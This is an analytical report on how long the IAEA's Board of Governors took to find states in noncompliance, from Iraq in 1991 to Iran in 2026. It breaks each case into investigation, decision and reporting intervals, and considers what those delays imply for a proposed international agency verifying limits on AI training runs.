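# How long the IAEA took to find states in noncompliance, and what the delays mean for an AI agency

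## From an inspector's discovery to a finding by the Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member states without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the Agency. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the Agency verifies the declaration.

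When a state breaks its agreement, the Agency's professional staff, the Secretariat, reports the facts to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Only the Board can make a finding, a formal decision that the state is in noncompliance, and it normally does so by resolution. In *Proliferation Alert!*, which draws on interviews with Agency staff, Findlay (2015) counts eight states that the Secretariat had reported for violations by then. The Board found six of them in noncompliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) but made no such finding for South Korea or Egypt. The time it took varied widely. The Board found Iran in noncompliance more than two years after the first report in 2003, and Syria almost four years after an air strike destroyed the country's reactor at Al Kibar in 2007.

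Delays that long matter for proposals to control advanced AI, some of which call for creating an international agency to verify limits on its development. The agency would have to monitor training runs, the continuous computations that produce an AI model from data, and a training run can finish within months. Whether an agency built like the IAEA could reach a finding in that time depends on which steps took the IAEA so long. To answer that, we first need to know the IAEA's procedure.

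### Who does what

The drafters of the Statute seem to have pictured an inspector who discovers a violation on site and reports it. The Department of Safeguards now does this work. Inspectors still visit sites, but analysts in Vienna also study satellite images, open publications and intelligence from member states, and a team for each country assesses all the material together. The department is headed by a Deputy Director General, a post that the Statute does not mention. Findlay writes that, in practice, this official decides whether a suspected breach is credible enough to take to the Director General, who heads the Secretariat.

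That decision can depend on very small amounts. In North Korea, inspectors at first found a mismatch of 60 grams between the nuclear material the country had declared and what they measured. Agency staff use the term "discrepancy" only for mismatches of at least 100 grams. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought the case should go to the Director General anyway, because he strongly suspected that there was more undeclared material and North Korea had been less than open from the beginning. The staff told the Director General after considerable debate.

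The Director General serves for four years under the authority and control of the Board. Under the Statute, his role is only to receive the inspectors' report and pass it to the Board. In practice, Directors General have chosen whether to settle a case inside the Secretariat or take it to the Board, and they have shaped the wording of the reports the Board receives.

Only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force. The Board's own penalties are weak. It can cut off nuclear assistance, ask for the return of equipment, and recommend that the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, suspend the state. Governors have rarely used these penalties because the state might respond by leaving the Agency and the treaty, as North Korea did. They can also formally report the finding to the Security Council. Journalists and diplomats often call this a referral, which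 is misleading because the Board does not hand the case over and the Agency keeps working on it.

### Article XII.C and the standard agreement

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the official route in a few sentences. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the Department of Safeguards, divides it into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who transmits the report to the Board. The Board then makes a finding, calls on the state to remedy the breach, and reports the noncompliance to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can take these last three steps in one resolution or several.

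The article uses three expressions about time, but none applies to the Board's own acts of finding a breach and reporting it. The Director General must transmit the report "thereupon". The state must remedy the breach "forthwith", and it risks penalties if it fails to do so "within a reasonable time". The lack of such wording for the Board may be partly because the drafters wrote the article for projects in which the Agency itself supplied material or equipment. That is why it refers to the "recipient State". Later practice extended it to all safeguards agreements.

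Those agreements follow a model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), and two of its paragraphs deal with suspected breaches without using the word noncompliance. Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it may call on the state to act without delay, even during a formal dispute over the agreement. Paragraph 19 lets the Board make the same reports that Article XII.C provides for if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the Board does not have to establish that a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A state that bars inspectors from a building can therefore be reported to the Security Council even if the inspectors never learn what was inside. The Board must first give the state every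 reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

| Step | Statute, Article XII.C | Standard agreement, paragraphs 18 and 19 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report to the Director General | "shall" | no provision | none |
| Director General reports to the Board | "shall thereupon" | takes such a report for granted | no number of days |
| Board decides whether there is a breach | left to what the Board "finds" | inability to verify is enough | none |
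| Board calls on the state to act | "shall" | "may" | only for the state |
| Board reports to the Security Council | "shall" | "may" | none |

The Agency can also refer a case to the Security Council without a finding of noncompliance. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, it must notify the Council if its work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", meaning threats to international peace and security. Findlay suggests that this route would suit a case with strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005, it cited this article alongside Article XII.C.

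### Whether the Board has a choice

The difference between "shall" and "may" became a dispute in 2003, when the United States wanted the Director General to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran to trigger an automatic report to the Security Council. The Agency's legal office advised that he could choose whether to use the word, and that the Board had discretion over whether to report a finding to the Security Council. Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser to the Agency, defends that reading on the ground that the Statute is not self-executing. A state's duties come from the agreement it signed, and some states with agreements are not members of the Agency.

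Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, takes the opposite view in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009). He argues that "shall" is mandatory and that the Agency broke its own Statute by waiting so long over Iran. He also argues that noncompliance is a technical fact for inspectors to establish, which leaves the Board nothing to deliberate about. Some diplomats argued that the Board may report when it likes because the Statute sets no timeline. Ford calls this a very poor argument, especially because those diplomats seemed to want no report at all.

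The Statute's wording favors Ford on the duty to report, but his claim that the Board has no judgment to make is harder to square with Article XII.C, under which the Board calls for a remedy of any noncompliance that it "finds to have occurred". Goldschmidt, who wants the Board to be much stricter than it has been, reads the text in much the same way. He says the Board need not make a finding if it judges that the circumstances do not warrant one, that it must report any finding it makes, and that the Statute sets no time limit for reporting. The Board can therefore delay both before and after a finding without clearly breaking a rule.

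In practice, the Board has followed the legal office's view. According to Findlay, it now considers itself free to decline to make a finding, to make one and hold back the report, to make one and report it immediately, or to report it "for information purposes only", a phrase that appears in no legal document and signals that the Security Council need not act. Since 2003 the Secretariat has avoided the word "non-compliance". It writes of "breaches" or "failures to report" and leaves the Board to decide whether they amount to non-compliance.

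### A verdict without a definition

The Board finds states in noncompliance without an agreed definition of the term, and neither it nor the General Conference has tried to settle on one. The 2001 edition of the Agency's safeguards glossary, which has no legal force, defined noncompliance as a violation of a safeguards agreement, but this leaves open what counts as a violation. Staff have working terms for smaller irregularities. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, and it becomes an "anomaly" if it involves a significant quantity of material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Refusing an inspector access is also an anomaly. No text specifies when anomalies amount to noncompliance.

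Australia proposed in 2004 that only breaches with possible implications for international peace and security should count as noncompliance. Findlay objects that the Security Council should judge those implications, and that small breaches can matter a great deal. North Korea's small amount of undeclared material turned out to be part of a weapons program, while South Korea's was not part of one.

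Peter Jenkins, a former British governor, examined the cases that the Board thought serious enough to report to the Security Council. In all of them he saw undeclared work connected with producing plutonium or enriched uranium, material kept outside safeguards, a policy of concealment, signs that the omissions were deliberate, and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make weapons. If Jenkins is right, governors have in practice asked for much more than paragraph 19 requires. Inspectors can document a missing declaration fairly quickly, but concealment and intent take longer to show, and an accused state will contest both.

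### Before the formal report

The Statute covers almost none of the many steps that come before a paper reaches the Board. An inspector who notices something odd first raises it on the spot with the plant operator or a state official. The Agency also routinely writes to the state after inspections, listing discrepancies and whether the state has cleared them up. If the matter stays open, the department asks for explanations, documents or further access. It sometimes calls the extra access a "visit" because that sounds less provocative than "inspection".

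The next level is diplomatic. The Director General can call in the state's ambassador in Vienna and hand over a written note, or write to a minister or the head of government. He can also raise the matter informally at the UN General Assembly, or fly to the capital, as Mohamed ElBaradei did with Libya. The Board usually hears about the matter only after these steps, and the first report is often oral. In Romania's case the Board received only an oral report, because the problem had already been solved. Before the Board discusses a written report, specialists from the department usually hold a technical briefing where governors can ask questions. The Secretariat uses these briefings to learn how far the Board is prepared to go, and drafts accordingly.

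The Agency has sound reasons for going slowly. Many breaches are clerical, and a quiet correction spares the state a public accusation and the Agency the embarrassment of making a mistaken one. This approach can also work. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Both governments then agreed to additional safeguards, and nine months later he reported significant progress.

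The same patience helps a state that has something to hide. Heinonen complains that ElBaradei's habit of postponing reports gave guilty governments time to clean up before the next inspection. He also claims that the Secretariat suspected South Korea at least ten years before it acted, though other former staff dispute this. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because this stage leaves hardly any public record.

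When a state stalls, the Agency has the legal power to request a special inspection, which goes beyond its routine access, if it judges the information it has to be inadequate. The Director General confirmed in 1992 that this covers sites the state never declared. But inspectors cannot force their way in if the state refuses. The Board can add pressure under paragraph 18, though the process has no deadline of its own. Goldschmidt argued that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to cooperate, with a special inspection to follow if it did not.

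### The Board's calendar and its votes

The Statute lets the Board decide when to meet. In practice it holds about five regular meetings a year, which Findlay places in March, June, September (usually two, one before and one after the General Conference) and December. It can also call an extraordinary meeting if a case requires one. In long cases governors tend to ask for a new report at each regular meeting, so the Board returns to the case about every three months. If a report in December leaves the Board undecided, the next serious discussion will probably be in March.

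The voting rule for a finding of noncompliance is easy to satisfy. Each Board member has one vote, a simple majority of those present and voting decides, and nobody has a veto. A quorum is two thirds of the 35 members, or 24. If only 24 attended and all of them voted, 13 votes would be enough. By contrast, the Statute requires a two-thirds majority for the budget.

Governors seldom use the rule. They prefer consensus, which Vienna diplomats call the "spirit of Vienna", and vote when consensus is clearly out of reach. The evidence is rarely overwhelming. Some governors want to give the accused state another chance, some are friendly to it, and the state may have a seat on the Board itself, as Iraq did in 1991. Many also prefer to keep a case in Vienna because any of the five permanent members can block action in the Security Council.

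In the cases the Board has put to a vote, the majority has shrunk each time, from Iraq in 1991 through North Korea and Iran to Syria in 2011. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, attributes this largely to the split between Western states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. He acknowledges that ambiguous data and technical difficulty may also have led governors to abstain.

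Delay also causes problems because the Board's membership changes. Under the Statute, 20 of the 35 members hold regional seats for two years and may not take the same kind of seat for the following term. If a case lasts more than two years, all 20 seats will have changed hands, and the new delegations, some without a technical expert of their own, have to learn the case from the beginning.

### A target for detection and none for judgment

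The Agency set itself target times only for detection. The standard agreement's stated aim is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The Secretariat has defined "timely" with targets that range from about one month, for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that could go into a weapon with little further processing, to about one year, for material such as natural or low-enriched uranium that would first need enrichment or time in a reactor. These targets are meant to let the Agency detect a diversion before the state could finish converting the material for use in a weapon.

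Findlay reports that the Secretariat regards these goals as criteria for planning inspections and measuring progress, not as rigid requirements. They work best for material that a state has declared, because inspectors know where to look for it. By Findlay's count, the Secretariat had discovered only one of the major cases by itself up to 2015, that of North Korea. The Department of Safeguards does have a goal for how quickly the Agency should notice a diversion of plutonium, but there is no such goal for how quickly the Board should decide what the diversion amounts to. If inspectors detect a diversion in exactly one month, the strictest goal, but the Board's next regular meeting is three months away and the governors then ask for one more report, half a year will have passed without anyone missing a deadline.

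### Three intervals

The total delay in a case is a poor guide to its causes, since a slow laboratory and a reluctant Board can cause delays of the same length. It helps to divide the delay into stages, with a new stage starting whenever responsibility passes from one body to another.

The investigation interval runs from the first specific alert that reaches the IAEA to the Secretariat report that supplies the facts for the Board's finding. The decision interval runs from that report to the finding, and the reporting interval runs from the finding to the Board's decision to report it to the Security Council. The length of the investigation interval depends on the inspectors and on the state, which can grant or refuse them access, while the length of the other two depends on the Board's governors.

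The start of the investigation interval is the least certain of these dates. Alerts come from rumors, press conferences and intelligence of doubtful origin, and counting from the first suspicion gives a longer interval than counting from the first named site. The other two intervals are more certain because resolutions and written reports are dated. The reporting interval can be zero.

Libya disclosed a secret nuclear weapons program in December 2003, and the Director General reported on it on February 20, 2004. On March 10 the Board found Libya in noncompliance and, in the same resolution, asked him to inform the Security Council. The investigation interval was about two months, the decision interval was 19 days, and there was no delay between the finding and the referral. Libya had confessed, though, and a confession removes most of what governors usually argue about.

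## How long each case took, from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2026

Libya's case took about eleven weeks from disclosure to finding. Iran's is usually said to have taken more than two years and Syria's almost four, but those figures are counted from different kinds of event. Iran's is counted from June 6, 2003, when the Director General sent the Board his first written report. Syria's is counted from September 6, 2007, when Israeli aircraft destroyed the building at Al Kibar. The Board received its first written report about the strike more than a year later.

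The Iran and Syria cases look much more alike in length when both are counted from the same kind of event. The world learned of Iran's undeclared plants at Natanz and Arak on August 14, 2002, when an Iranian opposition group held a press conference in Washington. The Board made its finding 1,137 days later, on September 24, 2005. Syria's case took 1,372 days from the air strike to the finding on June 9, 2011. Counted from the first written report to the Board, Iran's case took 841 days and Syria's about 930, based on Findlay's dating of the first Syrian report to November 2008. On both counts, Syria's case was longer by about a fifth or less.

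The bigger difference is the stage at which the delay occurred. The Board had a long report on Iran's breaches by November 10, 2003, but took another 684 days to make a finding, while European governments negotiated with Tehran. Syria restricted the Secretariat's access for years before the Secretariat delivered its concluding report on May 24, 2011, and the Board voted 16 days later.

### Rules for the count

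The investigation interval starts on the first day the Agency had something specific to follow up, such as a named site, a measurement or a confession, rather than a general suspicion. Several member states had briefed the Agency about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, so counting from the first suspicion would add about a decade to Iran's interval. North Korea also attracted suspicion early. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and was obliged to conclude a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but took more than six years. Its interval starts on May 25, 1992, when inspections under that agreement began, because samples from those inspections produced the first hard evidence.

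A finding of noncompliance does not always rest on the first report. For Iran, it rests on the report of November 10, 2003, which was the first to mention breaches and which the Board's 2005 resolution cites for the details. Counting from the first report, in June 2003, would move 157 days from the investigation to the decision, bringing the decision to the familiar total of 841 days.

The chair announced Romania's finding in a statement on the Board's behalf rather than in a resolution. It counts as a finding because the chair spoke of noncompliance and invoked Article XII.C. The chair also summed up the Board's discussions of South Korea and Egypt but did not declare either state in noncompliance, so those two cases have no finding.

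The count ends when the Board decides to report, even if the letter goes out later. Hans Blix, Director General from 1981 to 1997, signed his letter about Romania 15 days after the Board's decision.

| Case | First specific alert | Report behind the finding | Finding | Decision to report to the Security Council | Investigation (days) | Decision (days) | Reporting (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
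| Iraq | April 8, 1991 | July 11, 1991 | July 15 or 18, 1991 | same day | 94 | 4 or 7 | 0 |
| Romania | late April 1992 | June 16, 1992 | June 17, 1992 | same day | about 50 | 1 | 0 |
| North Korea | May 25, 1992 | March 31, 1993 | April 1, 1993 | same day | 310 | 1 | 0 |
| Iran 2003–06 | August 14, 2002 | November 10, 2003 | September 24, 2005 | February 4, 2006 | 453 | 684 | 133 |
| Libya | December 22, 2003, at the latest | February 20, 2004 | March 10, 2004 | same day | about 60 | 19 | 0 |
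| South Korea | August 2004 | November 2004 | none | none | about 3 months | no finding | no report |
| Egypt | September 2004 | February 14, 2005 | none | none | about 5 months | no finding | no report |
| Syria | September 6, 2007 | May 24, 2011 | June 9, 2011 | same day | 1,356 | 16 | 0 |
| Iran 2018–26 | 2019 at the latest | May 31, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | September 9, 2026 | more than 5 years | 12 | 454 |

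Some of these dates are open to question. Findlay's text puts the Iraqi finding on July 15, 1991, but his notes date the resolution July 18. Counting Syria's case from the strike starts it early, because the United States did not give the Agency its evidence that the building had been a reactor until April 24, 2008. Counted from that day, the investigation took 1,125 days and the whole case took 1,141, four days more than Iran's.

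The Board made its latest finding of noncompliance against Iran on June 12, 2025, 454 days before it decided to report Iran to the Security Council. The sources also disagree about this date. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters dispatch, gives June 12, 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives June 2026, which would leave only about three months before the decision to report. The 2025 date must be right, because AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026) describes a Board resolution of June 10, 2026, that demanded information and access and regretted that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance over the previous 12 months.

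### Where the days went

The Board has made seven findings, two of them on Iran. Six came within 19 days of the reports they were based on, but the 2005 finding on Iran took 684 days. The Board has delayed reporting a finding only in Iran's case, and it did so both times.

Most of the delay therefore seems to fall in the investigation, but the short decision intervals make the Board look faster than it was, because they start only when the Secretariat delivers the report that the governors act on. North Korea's interval is one day, although the governors had seen the main evidence on February 22, 1993, 38 days before the finding. Iran's 12-day interval in 2025 understates the Board's delay even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the Board had been passing resolutions since June 2020 that called on Iran to answer questions about possible undeclared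 activities, and none of them contained a formal finding of noncompliance.

The Secretariat sounds out governors before it drafts a report, so it can also hold back a damning one until they seem ready for it. The investigation interval may therefore include some delay caused by the Board's reluctance.

### Four quick findings

In April 1991, just after Iraq had lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and asked Blix to begin inspections immediately. The Council gave the job to Blix rather than the Agency because the United States in particular feared that Iraq, then a Board member, and its supporters there would disrupt the Board's decisions. Blix reported to the Board anyway, since Iraq's safeguards agreement was with the Agency.

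The IAEA nearly cleared Iraq after the first inspection. David Kay, who led some of the inspections, later said that the team's report would have stated that it had seen everything and that the Iraqis had nothing. The Secretariat never issued that report, because the second inspection found extensive undeclared work related to nuclear weapons. On July 11 Blix told the Board that Iraq had not complied, and within a week the governors agreed by 31 votes to 1, with three abstentions and only Iraq against. The resolution's 17 sponsors included all five permanent members of the Security Council. Few later cases could have moved this fast, because the Council had assumed a breach before the inspectors arrived and had given them powers far beyond those in Iraq's safeguards agreement.

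Romania reported itself after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, when the new government discovered that a research institute at Pitești had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. In late April 1992 the government asked the Agency for a special inspection "without delay", and inspectors confirmed its account in early May. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded Blix, wrote that the government had wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further. Blix told the Board on June 16 that the safeguards system was not designed to catch such small quantities, but that states still had to observe their agreements scrupulously. The Board needed only a day, because nobody had any reason to contest the facts. On June 17 the chair thanked the new government for coming forward and asked Blix to report the case to the Security Council "for information purposes".

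North Korea submitted its first declaration on May 4, 1992, ahead of schedule, but left out plutonium work at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Samples from the early inspections did not match the declared history and pointed to at least one earlier round of reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Agency spent the rest of the year trying to resolve the problem through talks. In September North Korea kept some inspectors out of facilities at Yongbyon. During the fourth inspection Blix telephoned the chief inspector and told him to have the North Koreans declare two suspected waste sites. In December he asked for "visits" to the sites, hoping the milder word would make them easier to accept.

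Blix then asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On February 22, 1993, he took the matter to a closed meeting of the Board, where governors saw American satellite images of a trench leading from the reprocessing building to an underground waste tank. Findlay says it was the first time a government's intelligence had been shared with the Board. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed directing North Korea to accept the inspection, but on February 25 the Board unanimously called access to the sites "essential and urgent". On March 12 North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix delivered a written report on March 31. On April 1, only 35 days after demanding access, the Board found North Korea in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2, with four abstentions.

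The Security Council was slower, taking 40 days to pass a resolution. Because China objected to anything stronger, the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argues that critics who cite the case as a failure of the treaty overlook how well detection worked, since the Agency exposed the breach and gave other governments credible evidence to act on. That is a fair defense of the inspectors and the Board's vote, but the Security Council did little with the early chance to act that the quick finding gave it.

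Libya confessed and was rewarded for it. The Director General reported that Libya was "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. The Board's resolution asked him to report to the Security Council "for information purposes only", the phrase used in the Romanian case. Findlay places this ten years after Romania, but it was almost twelve. Goldschmidt dates the resolution to March 2004, which fits the Council's meeting on the case on April 22, where the Council's president welcomed Libya's cooperation. That month the United States stopped applying its Iran–Libya sanctions law to Libya, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council. Goldschmidt cites the case as proof that a report to the Council need not lead to sanctions, so governors have less reason to fear making one.

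### Two cases without a finding

The Agency can also close a case quickly without a finding of noncompliance. In 2004 South Korea told the Secretariat about laboratory experiments that it had discovered while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The Director General reported in November that the government had not declared uranium metal, uranium that South Korean scientists had enriched with lasers, or the dissolving of irradiated fuel to obtain a solution containing plutonium. On November 26, about three months after inspectors began work, the Board decided not to adopt a resolution, though its chair concluded that the failure to report was "of serious concern".

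The Board first heard of Egypt's case in September 2004 and received the written report on February 14, 2005. Egypt had not declared imported and domestically produced uranium, experiments in which it irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium, or the designs of two facilities. The Board again responded only with a chairman's conclusion that encouraged Egypt to keep cooperating.

Goldschmidt thinks both were effectively cases of noncompliance and that the Board set bad precedents, partly for political reasons in South Korea's case. His argument is strong, because undeclared enrichment and plutonium work is hard to call a clerical error. The Secretariat did use softer language in its reports on these two states, writing that they "failed to report" activities, while it wrote of breaches by Iran and Libya. But it knew how governors would read those words, so the wording may be as much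 a result of the political judgment as a cause of it.

### What the quick cases had in common

No single trait explains the four quick findings. Romania and Libya supplied the facts themselves. Iraq's defeat in war and the Security Council's orders opened it to inspectors. North Korea denied everything, and the finding rested on laboratory measurements, satellite images and its refusal to let inspectors check them. But in each case, by the time governors voted, either little was left to investigate or the accused state had blocked the one step that could have cleared it.

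North Korea's case is the most useful of the four for designing an AI agency, since a government that hides a training run will probably not confess, and the agency cannot count on a war to open the data centers. In North Korea's case, refusing access to inspectors sped up the decision. The Board voted without knowing what was in the underground tank. It cited paragraph 19 of North Korea's agreement, which lets the Board act when the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. But a refusal could have that effect only after nine months of inspections and talks.

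None of these features guarantees a quick finding. Iran admitted in February 2003 that Natanz was an enrichment plant, but the Board took more than two and a half years to find it in noncompliance. South Korea confessed, and the Board made no finding. Syria kept denying that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor, yet the Board voted within 16 days of the concluding report.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the spring of 2004, when the Board had reports on both Libya and Iran. Goldschmidt points out that the two reports used nearly the same words about a breach of the obligation to comply. The Board made a finding on Libya in 19 days but put off the one on Iran for another year and a half. The rules were the same in both cases, so the difference in speed points to politics rather than procedure. Libya was giving up its program with American and British support, while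 Iran was bargaining over how much of its program it could keep.

Seven findings are too few to support much more than that. One of them, the Iranian finding of 2005, raises the average decision interval from about 9 days to about 105. The possible causes also overlap. Three of the four quick findings date from 1991 to 1993, soon after the Cold War, when the permanent members of the Security Council agreed more often than they do now, so the period may explain the quick votes as much as the evidence does.

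The sample is also biased, because it contains only the breaches that the Secretariat took to the Board. It leaves out cases that officials settled quietly and any that nobody has discovered. The intervals start at the alert rather than the breach. Romania's case took less than two months by this count, but the plutonium had gone undeclared for seven years before the alert.

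## Iran from 2003 to 2006, two years of deferral by the Board

On November 10, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, sent the Board a report on Iran's breaches. The Board discussed Iran at eight meetings over the next 21 months. It passed six resolutions and its chair issued two sets of conclusions, but it did not find Iran in noncompliance. It made that finding at the ninth meeting, on September 24, 2005, based on the 2003 report.

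### A deadline for October 2003

A month after an Iranian opposition group named Natanz and Arak in August 2002, ElBaradei asked Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, about the two sites. Aghazadeh promised to clarify everything and agreed to an October visit. According to Findlay, the visit did not take place until late February 2003, after what ElBaradei called "a long list of excuses". By then North Korea had just announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Security Council was divided over Iraq, and ElBaradei had few inspectors to spare.

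In Tehran the Iranians admitted that they were building two plants at Natanz to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, slightly for reactor fuel or to high levels that can be used in bombs. The Iranians denied that building the plants in secret broke any rule, because their arrangement with the Agency required them to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Every other state with such an arrangement had accepted a stricter rule requiring notice as soon as it planned a plant, but Iran did not accept that rule until later in 2003. The first breach that inspectors could document was therefore a less dramatic one, Iran's failure to report a shipment of uranium it had imported in 1991.

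ElBaradei told the Board about the visit on March 17, 2003, and sent his first written report on June 6. He wrote that Iran had failed to report the imported uranium, what it had done with the material, and where it had stored and processed it. The United States lobbied other governors for an immediate finding and pressed ElBaradei to use the word "non-compliance". He declined, calling the Agency's verification "work in progress". On June 19 the Board settled for a statement of concern and encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into the smaller plant at Natanz. This was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium gas, and Iran started it up the same month.

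This was the only meeting at which governors could fairly say that they knew too little. By August 26 ElBaradei had written a second report, in which he described more failures and complained that Iran provided information slowly and sometimes contradicted its earlier statements. Inspectors had also found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, although Iran claimed to have built its centrifuges without foreign help. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, said at the September meeting that the facts "would fully justify an immediate finding of noncompliance".

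The Board gave Iran a deadline instead. In a resolution of September 12, it used the language of paragraph 18 of the standard safeguards agreement, calling it "essential and urgent" that Iran remedy its failures by the end of October. It also asked ElBaradei for a report in November that would let it reach "definitive conclusions". John Bolton, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, took that last phrase to be code for a report to the Security Council. Findlay writes that nobody in Vienna seemed to read it that way.

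### The Tehran Declaration

Iran responded quickly to the deadline. On October 9 it admitted to years of unreported experiments in uranium conversion, the chemical processing that turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich. It had earlier denied testing the most difficult steps, and began to back away from that denial in August only after inspectors found traces of the work in waste samples. On October 16 Hassan Rouhani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told ElBaradei in Tehran that Iran would disclose all its past and present nuclear work within a week.

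On October 21 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom came to Tehran and issued the Tehran Declaration jointly with Iran. Iran promised to cooperate fully, to sign the Additional Protocol and to suspend its enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA". The Europeans offered nuclear technology once Iran had cleared up the suspicions. They told Iran that if it kept its promises and ElBaradei confirmed this, the Board should be able to settle the matter without the Security Council.

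Aghazadeh's letter to ElBaradei bore the same date. ElBaradei described its contents in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2003/75, November 10, 2003). Iran now admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002. It had previously blamed leaky valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms of gas. Iran also admitted that it had run a laser enrichment program for nine years with 30 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, and that it had irradiated 7 kilograms of uranium oxide and extracted a small amount of plutonium from part of it.

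ElBaradei concluded that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work and had breached its "obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. He added that there was no evidence to date linking the undeclared work to a weapons program. In the next sentence he warned that, given Iran's record of concealment, the Agency would need time before it could conclude that the program was entirely peaceful. Findlay thinks the remark about evidence was unnecessary and misjudged the Board's mood. Governors quoted it for months without the warning.

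On the day of the report Iran accepted the text of the Additional Protocol and said that it was suspending enrichment. Two days later President Mohammad Khatami said that Iran's future cooperation depended on the outcome of the Board meeting, according to Dawn's *Iran has complaints over IAEA report* (2003). When the governors met, the United Kingdom (2003) told them that scrutiny of Iran, and "appropriate action as a result", was vital to the safeguards system, but it did not mean a finding of noncompliance. In its resolution of November 26 the Board deplored Iran's concealment, used ElBaradei's terms "past failures" and "breaches", and promised to meet immediately if more serious failures came to light. Brill then read out a statement accusing the Agency of dismissing important facts that its own investigation had disclosed.

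Peter Crail and Jean du Preez, analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, count the European agreement among the main reasons why the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council in November (*IAEA Board Deplores Iran's Failure to Come into Full Compliance*, 2004). They also quote an American official, John Wolf, who claimed that the Board had "in essence" already found noncompliance that month. He had a point on the substance, since the Board had used the word "breaches", which the Agency's lawyers thought meant the same as "non-compliance". But the Board had deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance", which has consequences under the Statute.

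### Four deferrals in 2004

Iran's supposedly full disclosure turned out to be incomplete. In January 2004, after the Agency asked, Iran admitted that it also had designs for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2. The Agency had asked because Libya, which was giving up its own program, had bought P-2 designs from the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, which had also supplied Iran. On February 24 ElBaradei called the omission "a matter of serious concern". The omission looked like the kind of new failure that the Board had promised to meet about immediately, but the governors waited for their regular meeting in March.

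The Western governors disagreed among themselves at that meeting. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted a strong condemnation. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which usually wrote the first draft, wanted milder language so as "not to upset the applecart". The European Union supported Iran's request to take its case off the agenda, but ElBaradei insisted that it stay. Washington and Tehran both sent him private messages asking for help with the wording, and he recalled that the final text pleased both. The Board adopted it on March 13, three days after finding Libya in noncompliance.

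By June the case against Iran had grown. Iran said it had done only small-scale research on the P-2 centrifuge, but it had asked a European middleman about buying 4,000 magnets suitable for that machine. Inspectors had found uranium enriched to 36 percent and could not trace its origin. Iran had also postponed inspections from March to mid-April, which delayed the sampling. The Europeans proposed a sharp rebuke. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement on the Board had a clause added about every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and their chairman called on the Board to close the case, citing ElBaradei's statement in November about the lack of evidence. Just before the meeting Iran handed over a document of more than a thousand pages. Nobody had studied it yet, so the Board asked for another report by September. On June 18 the Board unanimously deplored Iran's lack of full and timely cooperation.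 It set no deadline this time, and Iran responded by resuming the manufacture and testing of centrifuges.

In September the questions turned to weapons. The Agency had information about work on high explosives and a missile re-entry vehicle, and Iran had razed a site at Lavisan where some of the suspected activity had taken place. The Board announced that it would decide in November "whether or not further steps are appropriate". In a 2012 case study that Findlay relies on for this period, Nima Gerami and Pierre Goldschmidt call this an implicit threat to find Iran in noncompliance.

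Iran escaped the threat as it had escaped the previous year's deadline. On November 14, the day before ElBaradei circulated his report, it signed the Paris Agreement with the three European governments and the European Union. Iran would again suspend all enrichment and reprocessing work, this time carefully defined, while working groups negotiated a long-term settlement. In return, the Europeans would not support a report to the Security Council. ElBaradei credited Iran with "good progress" in correcting its breaches but still described it as uncooperative in some areas. On November 29 the Board welcomed the agreement and made no finding of noncompliance. The United States objected in a nine-page statement.

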